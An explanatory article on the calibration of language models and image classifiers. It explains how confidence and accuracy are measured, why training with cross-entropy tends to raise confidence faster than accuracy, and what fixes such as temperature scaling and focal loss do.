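# Does more training make AI models more confident faster than it makes them accurate?

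## Confidence, accuracy and the gap between them

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every token that could come next. Its accuracy on a set of questions is the share it answers correctly. Its confidence is the probability, stated or implied by its output, that its answer is correct. The overconfidence gap is average confidence minus accuracy, so a model that is 90% confident on average but right on 70% of questions has a gap of 20 percentage points. Training usually raises accuracy and also changes confidence, but the two don't necessarily move together. If confidence rises faster than accuracy, the gap widens.

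The gap between confidence and accuracy matters most to people who cannot check an answer themselves, and that is often why they asked. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) argues that two models that are each right 90% of the time are not interchangeable if only one of them is less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

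### From raw text to a working assistant

Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous amount of text, adjusting its internal numbers, the weights, so that it gives more probability to the token that actually came next. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained to answer requests. Instruction tuning then trains it on example requests with good responses. In preference tuning, people compare several responses to one request, and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer, often using a second model that predicts those preferences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this sequence as standard. Correctness-only reinforcement learning, which papers call RLVR, uses tasks with checkable answers. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The *International AI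 Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives mathematics and computer code as the typical material.

The stages of training differ greatly in length. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every step of building an open model. For the 32-billion-parameter version, pretraining and two short follow-up phases took about 47 days, and everything after that took about nine. The order of the stages also varies. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that was tuned on examples and then trained with reinforcement learning, after which both steps were repeated. A before-and-after comparison of two released models can therefore mix the effects of several stages.

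Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which uses more computation at answer time but doesn't change the weights. The reasoning budget limits the length of this text. *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) tested one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on competition mathematics problems with different budgets. The model solved 9.2% of them with about 8,000 tokens and 78.8% with about 64,000, partly because 95% of attempts with the smaller budget reached the limit before producing an answer.

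Training affects accuracy indirectly, because reinforcement learning teaches a model how to use the tokens it has for thinking. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which introduced the o1 model, reports that accuracy rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. Slides for a reinforcement learning course at Stanford (2026) show response length and accuracy rising together during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. What the model learns can be quite specific to the training conditions. After Zavidnyi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with a cap of 8,000 tokens, it scored 56.5% when allowed 16,000 tokens and the same when allowed 64,000.

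### Where a confidence figure comes from

There are three common ways to put a number on a model's confidence, and they can give very different answers.

Token probability is the probability the model gives to the words or letter of its answer. For a multiple-choice question, this is easy to read off: it is the probability of the chosen letter, such as "B". For a longer answer, the probabilities of the tokens are multiplied together, so three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 make an answer with a probability of 0.36. The product shrinks with every extra token, which is why many researchers use the geometric mean instead. In this example it is 0.71.

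Sampled agreement can measure confidence in an answer even when the model words it in different ways. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", which are different strings with the same meaning. They asked the model each question repeatedly, had another model reduce each response to a short answer, and used the share of responses that gave the most common answer as the confidence.

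Stated confidence is the number or phrase a model produces when someone asks how sure it is. Ordinary users mostly have only this to judge the model's confidence by.

Suppose someone asks an imaginary model for the capital of Australia. The model gives the single word "Canberra" a probability of 35%, longer sentences naming Canberra another 25%, and sentences naming Sydney the remaining 40%. If it answers "Canberra", the token probability of that answer is 35%. Over many repetitions, about 60% of its answers name Canberra, so sampled agreement is 60%. When asked how confident it is, the model writes "95%". All three figures can be read correctly and still differ, because they measure different things.

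In real models, different measures of confidence can conflict. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small Qwen2.5 models to state their confidence from 0 to 100, and 13,121 of 15,000 replies were 90 or higher. They also offered the models a bet on the same questions, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and nothing for a pass. Answering gains points on average whenever the chance of being right is above two in three, so a model that is 90% sure should always answer. Yet the models passed 26.8% of the time on questions where they stated a confidence of 90 or higher. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that average stated confidence was 25 to 60 points above average token probability for the same answers.

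Token probability is also an imperfect measure of confidence, because it can change with the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took fixed answers from five open models on four question sets and changed only that text. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, which had asked for a guess and a probability. With the bare question, average confidence was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. With the original prompt, it was above accuracy in all 20. Whether models appear overconfident or underconfident can therefore depend on an easily overlooked choice of prompt, and a comparison between two training stages means little unless the measurement stays the same.

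### Calibration and how to score it

Calibration is the match between confidence and the frequency of being right. The usual illustration comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. In symbols, for every confidence level *p*,

$$\Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p.$$

An invented model will do for the arithmetic. It answers 100 questions, gets 60 right, and is always either 90% or 50% sure.

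| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% |
| 50% | 40 | 15 | 37.5% |

The model's average confidence is 74% and its accuracy is 60%, so the overconfidence gap is 14 points. Its confidence averages 80% when it answers correctly and 65% when it answers incorrectly.

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** sorts answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence. It takes the distance between confidence and accuracy in each bin and averages the distances, weighted by the number of answers:

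$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|.$$

Here *n* is the number of answers in bin *m*, and *N* is the total. The invented model scores 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.14.

The vertical bars in that formula remove the sign, so ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. If two models are each right on 70% of questions, and one is 90% sure of every answer while the other is 50% sure, both have an ECE of 0.20, though the first is overconfident by 20 points and the second underconfident by 20. If their answers are pooled in equal numbers, ECE is still 0.20, but the overconfidence gap is zero. The gap is the same sum without the bars, so ECE can never be smaller than the size of the gap but can easily be larger. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits calibration error into an overconfident part and an underconfident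 part that add up to the total. Most papers report only the total, so a rise in ECE after a training stage does not prove that overconfidence grew.

ECE's second weakness is that chance alone raises it. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers at 70% confidence, exactly seven will be right only about 27% of the time, and any other number counts as error. Small test sets and narrow bins make this worse.

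**The Brier score** needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence *p* and outcome *y*, where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

In the example, the 45 right answers at 90% confidence contribute 0.01 each, and the 15 wrong ones at 90% contribute 0.81 each. The 40 answers at 50% contribute 0.25 each, right or wrong. The total is 22.6, which divided by the 100 answers gives a score of 0.226, where lower is better.

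**Discrimination** is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Its usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(p_{\text{right}} > p_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p_{\text{right}} = p_{\text{wrong}}).$$

Sixty right answers and 40 wrong ones make 2,400 right-wrong pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,125 of them and the two tie in 1,050. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (1,125 + 525) / 2,400, or 0.69, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so adding ten points to all of them would not change it.

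A model can be perfectly calibrated and have no discrimination. If the invented model reported 60% confidence for every answer instead of using its two levels, its ECE would drop to zero, since 60% of its answers are right. But its AUROC would drop to 0.5, and nobody could use its confidence to tell which answers to double-check. Its Brier score would worsen from 0.226 to 0.240 because of this loss.

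The reason is that the Brier score responds to both properties. When all the answers in a bin share one confidence, it breaks up exactly:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}(\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}(\text{acc}_m - \text{acc})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \text{acc}(1-\text{acc}).$$

Resolution is large when high-confidence answers are right much more often than low-confidence ones. For the invented model, the terms are 0.020 − 0.034 + 0.240, which gives 0.226. Ghosh and colleagues used this breakdown on 842 questions for which they had several signals, after rescaling each signal using a separate set of questions. Stated confidence had a better ECE than sampled agreement (0.033 against 0.068), but it had half the resolution and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147), so anyone choosing by ECE alone would have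 picked the less useful signal. Stated confidence had stayed close to the average accuracy, much as a forecaster might give the same chance of rain every day.

The Brier score is also a **proper scoring rule**, meaning that its expected value is best when one reports one's true probability. If the true chance of being right is *q* and the report is *p*, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

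which is lowest at *p* = *q*. With a true chance of 70%, an honest report costs 0.21 on average and a claim of certainty costs 0.30. Plain distance has no such virtue. Score the same reports by how far they lie from the outcome, without squaring, and honesty costs 0.42 while certainty costs only 0.30, so exaggeration pays. This bears on training as much as on testing, because the training score settles which kinds of confidence the procedure favours. The logarithmic score that developers use in pretraining is a proper rule as well.

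### Which moved faster?

"More confident faster than more accurate" can mean that the gap between average confidence and accuracy widens, that confidence on wrong answers rises, or that confidence becomes less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. A single training run can show one of these changes without the others.

After further training, the invented model gets 80 of the 100 questions right, with an average confidence of 95% on right answers and 85% on wrong ones. Its overall average confidence is 93%, so the overconfidence gap has narrowed slightly, from 14 points to 13. By that measure, accuracy has kept up with confidence. But the model's average confidence on wrong answers has risen from 65% to 85%, so users get much less warning of its errors.

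Both things can happen together because the gap weights errors by how common they are. Rearranging the definition gives

$$\text{gap} = (\text{share wrong} \times \text{confidence when wrong}) - (\text{share right} \times \text{doubt when right}),$$

where doubt is 100% minus confidence. The early model comes to 0.40 × 0.65 − 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.14, and the later one to 0.20 × 0.85 − 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.13. Each error has become more confident, but there are half as many of them.

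Discrimination depends on more than these averages. The table shows two later models whose averages all match those in the example. Model A is 100% sure of 65 answers and gets 60 of them right. It is 80% sure of the other 35 and gets 20 right. Model B is 100% sure of 86 answers and gets 72 right. It is 50% sure of the other 14 and gets 8 right.

| | Early model | Later model A | Later model B |
|---|---|---|---|
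| Accuracy | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Average confidence | 74% | 93% | 93% |
| Overconfidence gap | 14 points | 13 points | 13 points |
| Confidence on wrong answers | 65% | 85% | 85% |
| ECE | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Brier score | 0.226 | 0.154 | 0.175 |
| AUROC | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Model A has become better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, while model B has become worse. Model B also has a narrower gap and a higher ECE than the early model. Its Brier score has still improved, mostly because it makes fewer mistakes.

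A model's average confidence on wrong answers can rise with training even if it becomes no more confident in any individual error, because the set of questions it gets wrong changes. Suppose the early model learned the answers to 20 of the 25 questions it used to get wrong at 50% confidence, and changed in no other way. It would be left with 15 errors at 90% and five at 50%, so its average confidence when wrong would rise from 65% to 80%. Researchers can distinguish this from growing confidence in persistent errors by following the same questions through training, but not by comparing the two averages alone.

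In published results, ECE and AUROC sometimes disagree about which model's confidence is better. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), the 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 was more accurate than the 4-billion one on a set of yes-or-no questions, 89.1% to 84.4%. Its ECE was better (0.100 against 0.149, where lower is better), but its AUROC was worse (0.778 against 0.817, where higher is better). Average AUROC across all seven question sets hardly differed between the two, so the result doesn't show that larger models generally have worse AUROC.

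### The arithmetic of a ceiling

Confidence cannot go above 100%, so the overconfidence gap cannot exceed the error rate. A model that is wrong on 40% of questions can be overconfident by at most 40 points, and one that is wrong on 5% by at most five. If confidence is already 98% and accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, the gap must shrink from 38 points to 20 or less, even if the model gets no better at judging its own answers. The invented model's gap shrank from 14 points to 13, but the largest possible gap shrank from 40 points to 20, so its overconfidence rose from 35% of the maximum to 65%.

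The same arithmetic applies to ECE. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE where accuracy is high.

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) shows that the gap between confidence and accuracy can change almost entirely because accuracy changes. A small model named dishes in photographs, some clean and others blurred, compressed or darkened. Its stated confidence averaged between 87% and 90% in all 19 conditions. On clean photographs it was right 99% of the time, which made it about nine points underconfident. In near darkness it was right 22% of the time, close to guessing among four options, and was overconfident by 65 points. ECE rose from 0.09 to 0.65 while stated confidence barely changed. If accuracy instead rose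 during training and stated confidence stayed the same, the model would appear to have learned calibration.

Discrimination is the better guide here, provided there are enough errors to measure it. On clean photographs, Ferdous measured an AUROC of 0.49 for stated confidence and 0.92 for token probability, but with 99% accuracy on 100 photographs, these figures depend on a single wrong answer. Under strong glare, with 13 wrong answers, the figures were 0.69 and 0.91, a smaller but somewhat more reliable difference. Highly accurate models generally pose this problem because they leave little room for a large overconfidence gap and make few errors from which to measure how confident they are when wrong.

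Developers could run these tests on most of the benchmarks they already use, because the tests need only a confidence score and a right-or-wrong mark for each answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures.

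## Why training raises confidence after the answers stop improving

Researchers first studied the simplest cause of overconfidence in classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list, for example to identify the animal in a photograph. Developers usually train a classifier for many epochs, or full passes through the same labelled examples. After enough epochs, the model may label every training example correctly. Further training still changes its weights, which mainly makes it more confident.

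A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the label it chooses. It corresponds to a language model's token probability, because choosing the next token is classification with a very long list of labels.

### A loss with no lowest point

A classifier computes a score *z* for each label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

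Training tries to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is the logarithmic score under another name. If *y* is the correct label, the loss is

$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

A model that gives the correct label a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it 99% has a loss of 0.01. The gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each score, is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y],$$

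where the last term is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. Training moves the scores against this gradient. The correct label's score goes up in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is its probability, and every other score goes down in proportion to that label's own probability. The correct label becomes the model's answer as soon as its score is the highest. But the push continues after that, because no finite scores give a probability of exactly 1.

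With two labels, only the margin *m* matters, which is the correct label's score minus the other one. The formulas shrink to

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}, \qquad L = \log(1+e^{-m}), \qquad \frac{dL}{dm} = -(1-p).$$

The answer is right if the margin is positive. Multiplying every score by the same number greater than 1 makes positive margins larger and negative margins more negative. No margin changes sign, so every answer stays the same. The loss falls on examples the model gets right and rises on those it gets wrong. If the model gets all its training examples right, a larger multiplier always lowers the training loss, so the loss has no minimum.

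Suppose a model gets every training example right with a margin of 2. On test questions it is right 90% of the time, with a margin of 2 when right and −2 when wrong. The table shows what happens if further training doubles or triples the margins and changes nothing else.

| Size of margin | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| Training loss | 0.127 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
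| Test accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Test loss | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Overconfidence gap | −1.9 points | 8.2 points | 9.8 points |

The test loss rises because the loss on each wrong answer grows by about 2 with each step, while the loss on each right answer can fall by at most 0.127. By the last column, the gap between confidence and accuracy is close to its maximum of 10 points. The test loss would be lowest at a margin of about 2.2, where confidence matches accuracy at 90%.

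A proper scoring rule can lead to overconfidence because it favours true probabilities only for the examples it scores. A model that gets all its training examples right is calibrated on them only at 100% confidence, and it is overconfident if it is just as sure about new questions, some of which it gets wrong. Training in a single pass over vast text is different because nearly all of the text is new to the model when it arrives.

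### How fast the weights grow

In a linear classifier, each score is a weighted sum of the input's features. Training data are linearly separable if some set of weights gets every example right. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that on such data the weights **w** grow with the logarithm of training time *t*:

$$\mathbf{w}(t) = \hat{\mathbf{w}} \log t + \boldsymbol{\rho}(t).$$

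The vector ŵ is fixed, and the remainder ρ stays bounded for almost every dataset. A rough argument shows where the logarithm comes from. When the margin is large, the gradient is close to e^(−m). If the margin grows at that rate, then

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = e^{-m}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = \log(t + C).$$

The weights grow more and more slowly but never stop growing. They roughly double in size between a thousand training steps and a million, and the training loss shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of steps.

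The direction of the weights determines the answers, and their length affects only the confidence. The direction very slowly approaches ŵ, whose boundary is as far as possible from the closest training examples, so accuracy can still improve long after the model has stopped making training errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as mostly lengthening the weights while slowly rotating them towards that boundary. If the final boundary puts even one held-out example on the wrong side, the held-out loss eventually grows with log *t* as well.

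The theorem covers linear models, but *Position* (2026) notes that later work extended it to homogeneous deep networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. The direction the weights approach can depend on the training algorithm, and Soudry and colleagues found a different one with Adam, a popular alternative to plain gradient descent. But with any algorithm, the weights must keep growing for the loss to approach zero, because no finite weights bring it to zero. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, can stop the growth, and so can mislabelled or ambiguous examples that the model can't fit.

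Soudry and colleagues also trained an image network without such a penalty on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Epoch | 50 | 400 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of last-layer weights | 13.6 | 20.3 | 25.9 | 27.5 |
| Training error | 4% | 0.07% | 0% | 0% |
| Validation error | 12.4% | 9.1% | 8.92% | 8.9% |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.01 | 1.18 |

The second half of training reduced the error on held-out images by only 0.02 points, but the loss on them rose by 17%.

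### Image networks during training

Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. When they reduced the size of the training steps at epoch 250, loss and error on test images both dropped immediately. Over the rest of training, the loss rose while the error fell from 29% to 27%. They also compared a five-layer network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer network of a 2016 design. The older design got 44.9% of the test images wrong and had an ECE of 0.049. The newer one got only 27.8% wrong, but its ECE was 0.165 and its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

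Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs and measured its test loss separately on the images it got right and wrong. After epoch 150, its average test loss rose entirely because of the images it got wrong, while the loss on the images it got right kept falling. Its probabilities became more concentrated on a single label for both groups. Its accuracy on the training images had reached 100% by epoch 300, yet more of those images moved into the highest confidence bin over the next 50 epochs.

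A network of this type finished with a test error of 4.95% and an ECE of 0.044. That ECE is low, but it is close to the maximum that overconfidence could produce at that error rate.

Researchers disagree about how much a rising test loss matters. Soudry and colleagues argue that it doesn't mean the model is getting worse, and recommend using the validation error to decide when to stop training. Guo and colleagues conclude that the network becomes more accurate while its probabilities become less reliable. The disagreement is about what the model is for, since a rising loss doesn't harm someone who only needs its answers. Stopping early can also make those answers less accurate. When Mukhoti and colleagues picked the point in training with the best validation ECE, calibration on the test images improved but the test error was significantly higher.

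If growing weights cause the overconfidence, then restraining them should reduce it. Guo and colleagues varied the strength of weight decay and found that calibration kept improving well beyond the setting that gave the best accuracy. Mukhoti and colleagues changed the loss instead. Focal loss multiplies the usual loss by a factor that shrinks as the correct label becomes more probable:

$$L_{\text{focal}} = -(1-p)^{\gamma} \log p.$$

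With γ = 3, an example whose correct label already has a probability of 90% has only about 0.4% of the effect on the weights that it would have under cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100, this setting reduced a 50-layer network's ECE from 0.175 to 0.051 and its test error from 23.3% to 22.8%. But on a set of movie reviews, the same change made another model underconfident, raising its ECE from 0.074 to 0.161.

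They also ran a much simpler test, using a model with two weights and data in which they had flipped 10% of the labels. Cross-entropy and focal loss produced the same boundary between the classes, but cross-entropy gave almost every wrong answer a confidence above 90%, while focal loss gave much lower figures. This difference is weaker evidence against cross-entropy than it seems, because even an ideal model could not identify the flipped labels and would be about 90% confident in most of those errors.

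### Fine-tuned language models

The same pattern appears in fine-tuning, where developers train a pretrained model further on a particular task. Instruction tuning is one form of this, but early studies mostly trained language models as classifiers. In *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned two pretrained models, T5 and RoBERTa, to judge the sentiment of reviews, sort texts by topic and decide whether one sentence follows from another. They varied the difficulty of the task, the number of training examples, training steps and adjustable weights, the size of the model, and whether it had been pretrained.

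They describe two phases. In the first, accuracy and confidence both rise, and ECE goes up or down depending on which rises faster. In the second, accuracy levels off while confidence keeps rising, so ECE increases. Average confidence on wrong answers rose throughout both phases.

The fine-tuning method affected which phase a model was in. With adapters (small trainable modules inserted into a frozen model), accuracy was already near its limit, and making the modules larger mostly raised confidence and expected calibration error (ECE). With soft prompts (a few trainable vectors placed before the text), adding capacity raised accuracy and confidence at nearly the same rate, and ECE fell. Even then, the models became more confident in their wrong answers.

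Part of that rise could come from a change in which questions the models got wrong, though this objection is weaker for the second phase, when accuracy barely changes.

At the end of training, T5 labeled 86.5% of the sentence pairs correctly, but its average confidence was 94.9%, about eight points higher. Its confidence averaged 96.5% when it was right and 84.1% when it was wrong. On ANLI, a collection of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool such models, it was right 31.3% of the time, no better than guessing among the three labels. Its average confidence there was still 85.6%, and it was slightly more confident when wrong than when right.

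He, Chen and Zhu (2023), in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, found that confidence also rises on inputs unrelated to the task. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to recognise pairs of questions with the same meaning, then gave it unrelated text from Wikipedia. Throughout training it was more confident on this text than on real question pairs, and after three epochs its average confidence was nearly 100%.

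### Correcting confidence with one number

If training has mainly made all the scores too large, it should be possible to fix the probabilities by making them all smaller. Temperature scaling does this by dividing every score by the same number *T*, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Developers choose the temperature *T* that gives the lowest loss on held-out examples with known answers. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it, but neither changes which answer scores highest. In the two-label example, a temperature of about 1.8 lowers the confidence at a margin of 4 to 90%.

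For the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling reduced ECE from 0.165 to 0.013 and left the error at 27.8%. They also tried a more flexible correction, with a separate multiplier for each of the 100 classes, but the multipliers came out nearly equal and ECE was again 0.013. This suggests that most of the miscalibration came from scores that were too large by about the same factor for every answer, which is what growing weights would produce. The best temperature also rose steadily during training, as expected if the scores were growing too fast.

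Temperature scaling divides all of a model's scores by the same number, which adds no information about which answers are wrong. With two labels, the order of the confidences doesn't change, so AUROC stays the same, though with more labels the order can change. Chen and colleagues compared temperature scaling with a second T5 model, which they trained on held-out questions to predict whether the first model's answer was right.

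| T5 on sentence pairs | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence when right | 96.5% | 91.6% | 84.7% |
| Confidence when wrong | 84.1% | 74.2% | 45.8% |
| ECE | 0.084 | 0.028 | 0.122 |

Temperature scaling gave the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), but wrong answers still had an average confidence of 74%. The second model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much more clearly. Its ECE was worse because it was underconfident overall, which may be easier to correct than poor separation.

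A temperature chosen on one kind of question may also fail on another. With the temperature that had worked well on ordinary sentence pairs, T5 averaged 75.5% confidence on the ANLI pairs but 31.3% accuracy. He et al. concluded that neither temperature scaling nor early stopping could fix near-certainty on unrelated text.

When labelled questions are scarce, developers need another way to choose the temperature. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) describes an attempt to match a tuned language model's confidence to that of its well-calibrated base model. Doing this on every question made the tuned model underconfident, because its accuracy had risen above the base model's confidence. On questions where the two models disagreed, the fitted temperature became very high.

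### Overconfidence with other causes

A model can be overconfident without being large enough to memorise its training data, as Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) showed in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*. They analysed logistic regression, the two-label linear classifier from the example above, under conditions that should favour good calibration. The data came from a logistic model, and there were many more examples, *n*, than weights, *d*. They proved that when *n* and *d* are both large, the fitted model is overconfident at every confidence level between 50% and 100%, by an amount roughly proportional to *d*/*n*.

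A model fitted to a finite sample learns some chance patterns along with the real ones, so part of its score on a new example is noise. The true probability therefore tends to be closer to 50% than the score implies. This happens even when the weights don't grow without limit and training stops at the exact minimum of the training loss. In simulations with 100 weights, overconfidence was larger when there were fewer examples per weight. Doubling the number of independent examples would roughly halve the overconfidence, but a second pass through the same examples would not.

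Bai and colleagues also produced underconfidence by replacing the logistic function with an unusual one they designed. In their simulation, the effect was weak and appeared only at confidence levels between 50% and 51%. Overconfidence is therefore the normal result for models of this kind, but not a mathematical necessity.

Evidence from newer image models suggests that calibration need not get worse as accuracy improves. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tested 180 models from 16 families. Some of the newest and most accurate were also among the best calibrated, notably MLP-Mixer and Vision Transformers, which adapt a language-model design to images. They kept their advantage after temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's overall level of confidence, so overall over- or underconfidence does not fully explain the older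 families' worse calibration.

Neither model size nor the amount of pretraining data explained the difference. Within most families, larger models were more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. For one family, Minderer and colleagues compared pretraining sets of 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. The larger sets improved accuracy, but one model's ECE after temperature scaling barely changed (0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185). They suspect the network's design matters most, but did not isolate which part. When they varied only the length of pretraining, they saw the older pattern again, with longer-trained models more accurate but worse calibrated.

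## Pretraining: more text and larger base models

Pretraining lowers the same logarithmic loss that makes image classifiers overconfident, yet base models are usually well calibrated, at least on short answers. The main difference is that a model gets many of its predictions wrong when it trains on new text, and overconfidence in those predictions raises the loss.

### Where the push towards certainty stops

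Take all the questions on which a model gives its favourite answer a probability of *c*, and suppose that this answer is right for a share *a* of them. Further training could multiply the odds of the favourite answer by e^τ on all these questions at once. A positive τ makes the model more confident and a negative one makes it less confident. Apart from a constant, the average loss becomes

$$L(\tau) = -a\tau + \log(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}), \qquad \text{with slope} \quad \left.\frac{dL}{d\tau}\right|_{\tau=0} = c - a.$$

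The slope of the loss is confidence minus accuracy, so the loss falls as confidence moves towards accuracy and is lowest when the two are equal. A classifier that gets all its training examples right has an accuracy of 1, so training never stops raising its confidence. On new text, accuracy is below 1, and training stops raising confidence once it matches accuracy.

Nakkiran and colleagues consider a model that assigns 70% confidence to its answers on some group of questions but gets only 60% of them right. If training lowers its confidence to 60%, the loss rises by 0.154 on each question it gets right and falls by 0.288 on each one it gets wrong, so the average loss falls by 0.023. They argue that a well-trained base model should already have made such an easy reduction.

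However, the gain from correcting overconfidence shrinks roughly with the square of the gap. A model overconfident by one point instead of ten would gain only about 0.0002, so pretraining puts very little pressure on models to correct small errors.

### From tokens to meanings

The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, and the pretraining loss directly scores the probability the model gives that letter. It is much less obvious why a model should be calibrated on open questions, because the loss scores exact wordings rather than their meaning.

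To become less sure that the capital of France is Paris, a model has to make every wording of that answer less likely. It also has to start with the first token, often before it has named any city. The adjustment multiplies the probability of each possible next token by

$$1 - g + g\,e^{\tau},$$

where *g* is the chance that a response continuing from that token will end up giving the favourite answer. The probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. Lowering 70% to 60% requires e^τ to be 0.643. A response that opens with "Paris" gets a factor of 0.643, and one that opens with "Rome" gets a factor of 1. The word "The" can open a sentence about either city, and if 70% of such sentences go on to name Paris, its factor is 0.75.

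The model can therefore make the adjustment only if it can estimate, before it starts writing, which answer it will give, though it does not need to identify the correct answer. It cannot make this estimate for problems that it has to work through.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, for any way of grouping strings into answers, a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They also prove that a small extra circuit could make the adjustment in a model that had the necessary estimates, so a model could represent the correction. But the argument also assumes, without proof, that pretraining finds every correction that is easy to learn. This assumption is plausible and has partial support from earlier theorems about neural networks.

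The argument is also about whether a model agrees with the text it learned from, which does not always match the facts. Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because its correct answers differ from what people usually write.

### Over 650 tests of the theory

Nakkiran and colleagues tested base and tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (grade school) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. They asked for answers as a single word or phrase, as a full sentence or, for the mathematics problems, after written reasoning. Every prompt included five worked examples in the required style.

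The study sampled 50 responses to each question and measured the model's confidence by how often its answers agreed. It counted the model as right if its most common answer was correct. To measure calibration, it used a smoothed version of expected calibration error (ECE) that avoids sharp boundaries between bins.

| Model and style of response | What the theory predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base, answers at once | Calibrated | Nearly all well calibrated |
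| Base, reasons first | No guarantee | Underconfident in mathematics |
| Tuned, answers at once | No guarantee | Often miscalibrated, typically overconfident |
| Tuned, reasons first | No guarantee | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

The top row is the real test of the theory, because the theory makes a definite prediction only there. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated in that row, and it made little difference whether they answered in a word or a sentence. The results in the other three rows also fit the theory, but they hardly test it, because good calibration there would have fit it too.

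Nakkiran and colleagues got a cleaner view of the effect of tuning by comparing three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one trained on example requests and responses, and one that had also gone through preference tuning. The preference-tuned model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. Training on examples uses the same logarithmic loss as pretraining, which is a proper scoring rule. Direct preference optimisation, the preference-tuning method, does not use this loss. The result is what one would expect from the theory, but one family of models is not enough to establish that the loss is the reason.

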